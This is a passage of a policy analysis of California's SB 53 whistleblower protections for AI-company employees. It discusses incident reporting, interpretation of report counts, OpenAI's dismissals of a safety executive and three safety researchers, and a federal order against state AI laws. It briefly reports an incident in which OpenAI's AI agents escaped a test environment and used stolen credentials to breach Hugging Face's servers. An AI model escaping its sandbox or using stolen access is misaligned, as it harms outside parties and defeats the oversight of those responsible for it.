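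The study's summary calls on California to strengthen its capacity for evaluating AI and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Its list of the most important decisions includes which companies the rules should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how officials should triage incident information. The summary does not mention whistleblowers, but they belong in that discussion because, without them, an official who receives an incomplete incident report may have no way of learning what the company left out.

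Michael Chen, another co-author, now works at the Office of Emergency Services (OES), one small sign that the state is acquiring expertise. But the protections don't cover warnings to OES about dangers that break no law, so its expertise will help an employee who reports such a danger only if the Attorney General shares the report with OES.

A reviewer could send the Attorney General's office a realistic but invented report, with the office's agreement, and record how long the report took to reach someone who could interpret the test results in it. If that took three weeks, the office would be too slow to help an employee whose company plans to release a dangerous model in two weeks.

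### What a low number of reports would mean

The state does not have to publish figures on covered employees' warnings until 1 January 2027, from which date the Attorney General's first annual report is due. Court records will show only some disputes, because an employee may settle before suing or have to take her claim to private arbitration. A reviewer should also ask the Labor Commissioner about complaints, and the Attorney General about warnings that led to an investigation but no lawsuit.

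If the first annual report records no warnings, it could be because no covered employee saw a catastrophic danger, or because managers fixed every problem raised internally. It could equally be because employees didn't know about the right, didn't think they were covered, didn't believe that anyone would act, or were afraid to speak up.

Known incidents can help explain a low number of warnings. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reports that OpenAI disclosed this only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and that outside investigators uncovered at least one other incident, which OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks.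 The Attorney General could compare the dates of such incidents with the warnings the office received. If employees knew about several serious incidents but sent no warnings, the low number would point to a problem with the channel.

A high number of reports isn't necessarily bad news either. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The reports may not be the cause, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer rules, but the correlation is a good reason not to count each report against the company.

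### The January dismissal at OpenAI

OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the firing came within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. *The Wall Street Journal*, which they link to, identified the product as an "adult mode". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

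The dismissal and OpenAI's stated reason for it are public. People dispute whether her objections contributed to it, and the timing alone cannot prove that they did or didn't. Sayidali and her co-authors present the case as part of a pattern of silencing insiders, but they accept that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation.

SB 53's new right would probably not have helped her, even if her account is correct. Harm to children from sexual material, though serious, is hard to fit into SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and it is unclear whether her job made her a covered employee. New York's broader test would have given her a better argument.

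Section 1102.5 might have protected her if she had told a manager that she reasonably believed the launch would break a law, such as one protecting children online. If she could link that warning to her dismissal, OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have fired her anyway over the discrimination accusation. Unlike outsiders, a court could have compared how OpenAI treated her with how it treated other executives facing similar accusations.

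### The three researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn

OpenAI announced on 1 October 2026 that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relays a more specific allegation from *The Wall Street Journal* that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

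The researchers replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, saying they did not believe their dealings with outsiders fell "outside the mandates of our jobs". Korbak had been a point of contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Balesni wrote that the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

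OpenAI answered on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that the company was no more specific. Outsiders cannot decide who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised them to share. Turner, Scorah and Koch side firmly with the researchers, but they help whistleblowers for a living and rely largely on the researchers' own statements.

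The table takes each researcher's account as true and asks whether SB 53's right to warn about a catastrophic danger would have applied.

| Researcher | Researcher's account | Protection under SB 53's new right |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job | None for what he told METR |
| Wang | She accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left accessible to her, and reported it within minutes | None for opening or reporting the email |
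| Balesni | OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations; he had removed sensitive details from what he shared | None for what he told those organisations |

All three were probably covered employees, since the definition refers to critical safety incidents and losing control of a model is one of them. But SB 53 protects disclosures only to certain recipients. It does not protect what an employee tells an outside evaluator, even one the company invited in, because an evaluator is neither an official nor a manager. Section 1102.5 has the same gap. Korbak would have had legal protection for giving evidence of a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, but not for giving it to METR, whose task was to investigate what had gone wrong.

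Any of the three might still have a claim based on something else. If Balesni had warned his managers about a specific catastrophic danger, and this contributed to his dismissal, SB 53 would apply whatever reasons OpenAI gave. Part of his work was keeping AI systems easy to monitor, but general arguments for doing so might not be specific enough. The open letter would not support a claim, because they wrote it after OpenAI fired them. The Associated Press story mentions no claim under SB 53, though a dispute could begin privately.

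This gap will matter more as companies give evaluators greater internal access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called giving them "employee-like access" a great idea less than three weeks before the dismissals. Staff who work with evaluators every day will sometimes have to decide on the spot what they may tell them. California could protect employees who share evidence of a catastrophic danger with an evaluator their company has engaged. The evaluator would usually have a duty of confidentiality, so the risk to trade secrets would be modest.

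Companies could reasonably object that an evaluator may work for several competitors and that a developer needs some control over which files leave the company. If any employee could lawfully bypass that control, some developers might invite fewer evaluators. Limiting the protection to evidence relevant to the evaluation would address much of this objection, but developers would still have some incentive to invite fewer evaluators.

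The researchers also feared that how OpenAI talked about their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. This could happen even if the company acted fairly, because their former colleagues cannot see the evidence either. A cautious employee may decide it is safer to tell evaluators as little as possible.

### Employees who speak publicly

Many AI employees now criticise their industry publicly. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported in February that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within a week of each other and warned of risks. In October, former OpenAI safety worker David Robinson published an essay that attacked the company's culture and called for precautions like those in the nuclear industry, according to NEWSRADIO 1040 WHO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*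 (2026) cites *Pacing the Frontier*, an open statement from July signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. Two years earlier, the right to warn letter had 13 signatories, six of them anonymous.

None of this shows that SB 53 works, because the people who resigned and spoke publicly did not use its channels. The law also would not have protected them if they had revealed confidential information to the press. Their openness probably has more to do with their bargaining power. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), citing Axios, describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers, who may also have considerable freedom to discuss their work publicly.

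A junior tester on a work visa has no such leverage. She is also more likely to know about one alarming test result than to have a view on the industry's direction, and publishing that result would break her confidentiality agreement. A reviewer who saw famous researchers arguing with their employers online could easily overestimate how safe the tester feels.

### The federal order against state AI laws

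President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 to prevent, in the order's words, "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". It directs the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI regulations and threatens to withhold high-speed internet funding from states that do not comply, the San Francisco Public Press reported that month.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. Singer and colleagues were still advising California on how to implement the law eleven months after the order. But the order has made the law's future less certain. An employee who reports a danger today may need the law's protection in a lawsuit two years from now, and by then the company could argue that federal law has displaced it.

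As with the Great American AI Act draft, section 1107.1 is more exposed to a legal challenge than section 1102.5, which does not single out AI. But a successful challenge to the rest of SB 53 could indirectly weaken section 1102.5. If a court struck down the duty to follow a published framework, an accountant who reported that her company had skipped a promised safety test would no longer be reporting a violation of that duty.
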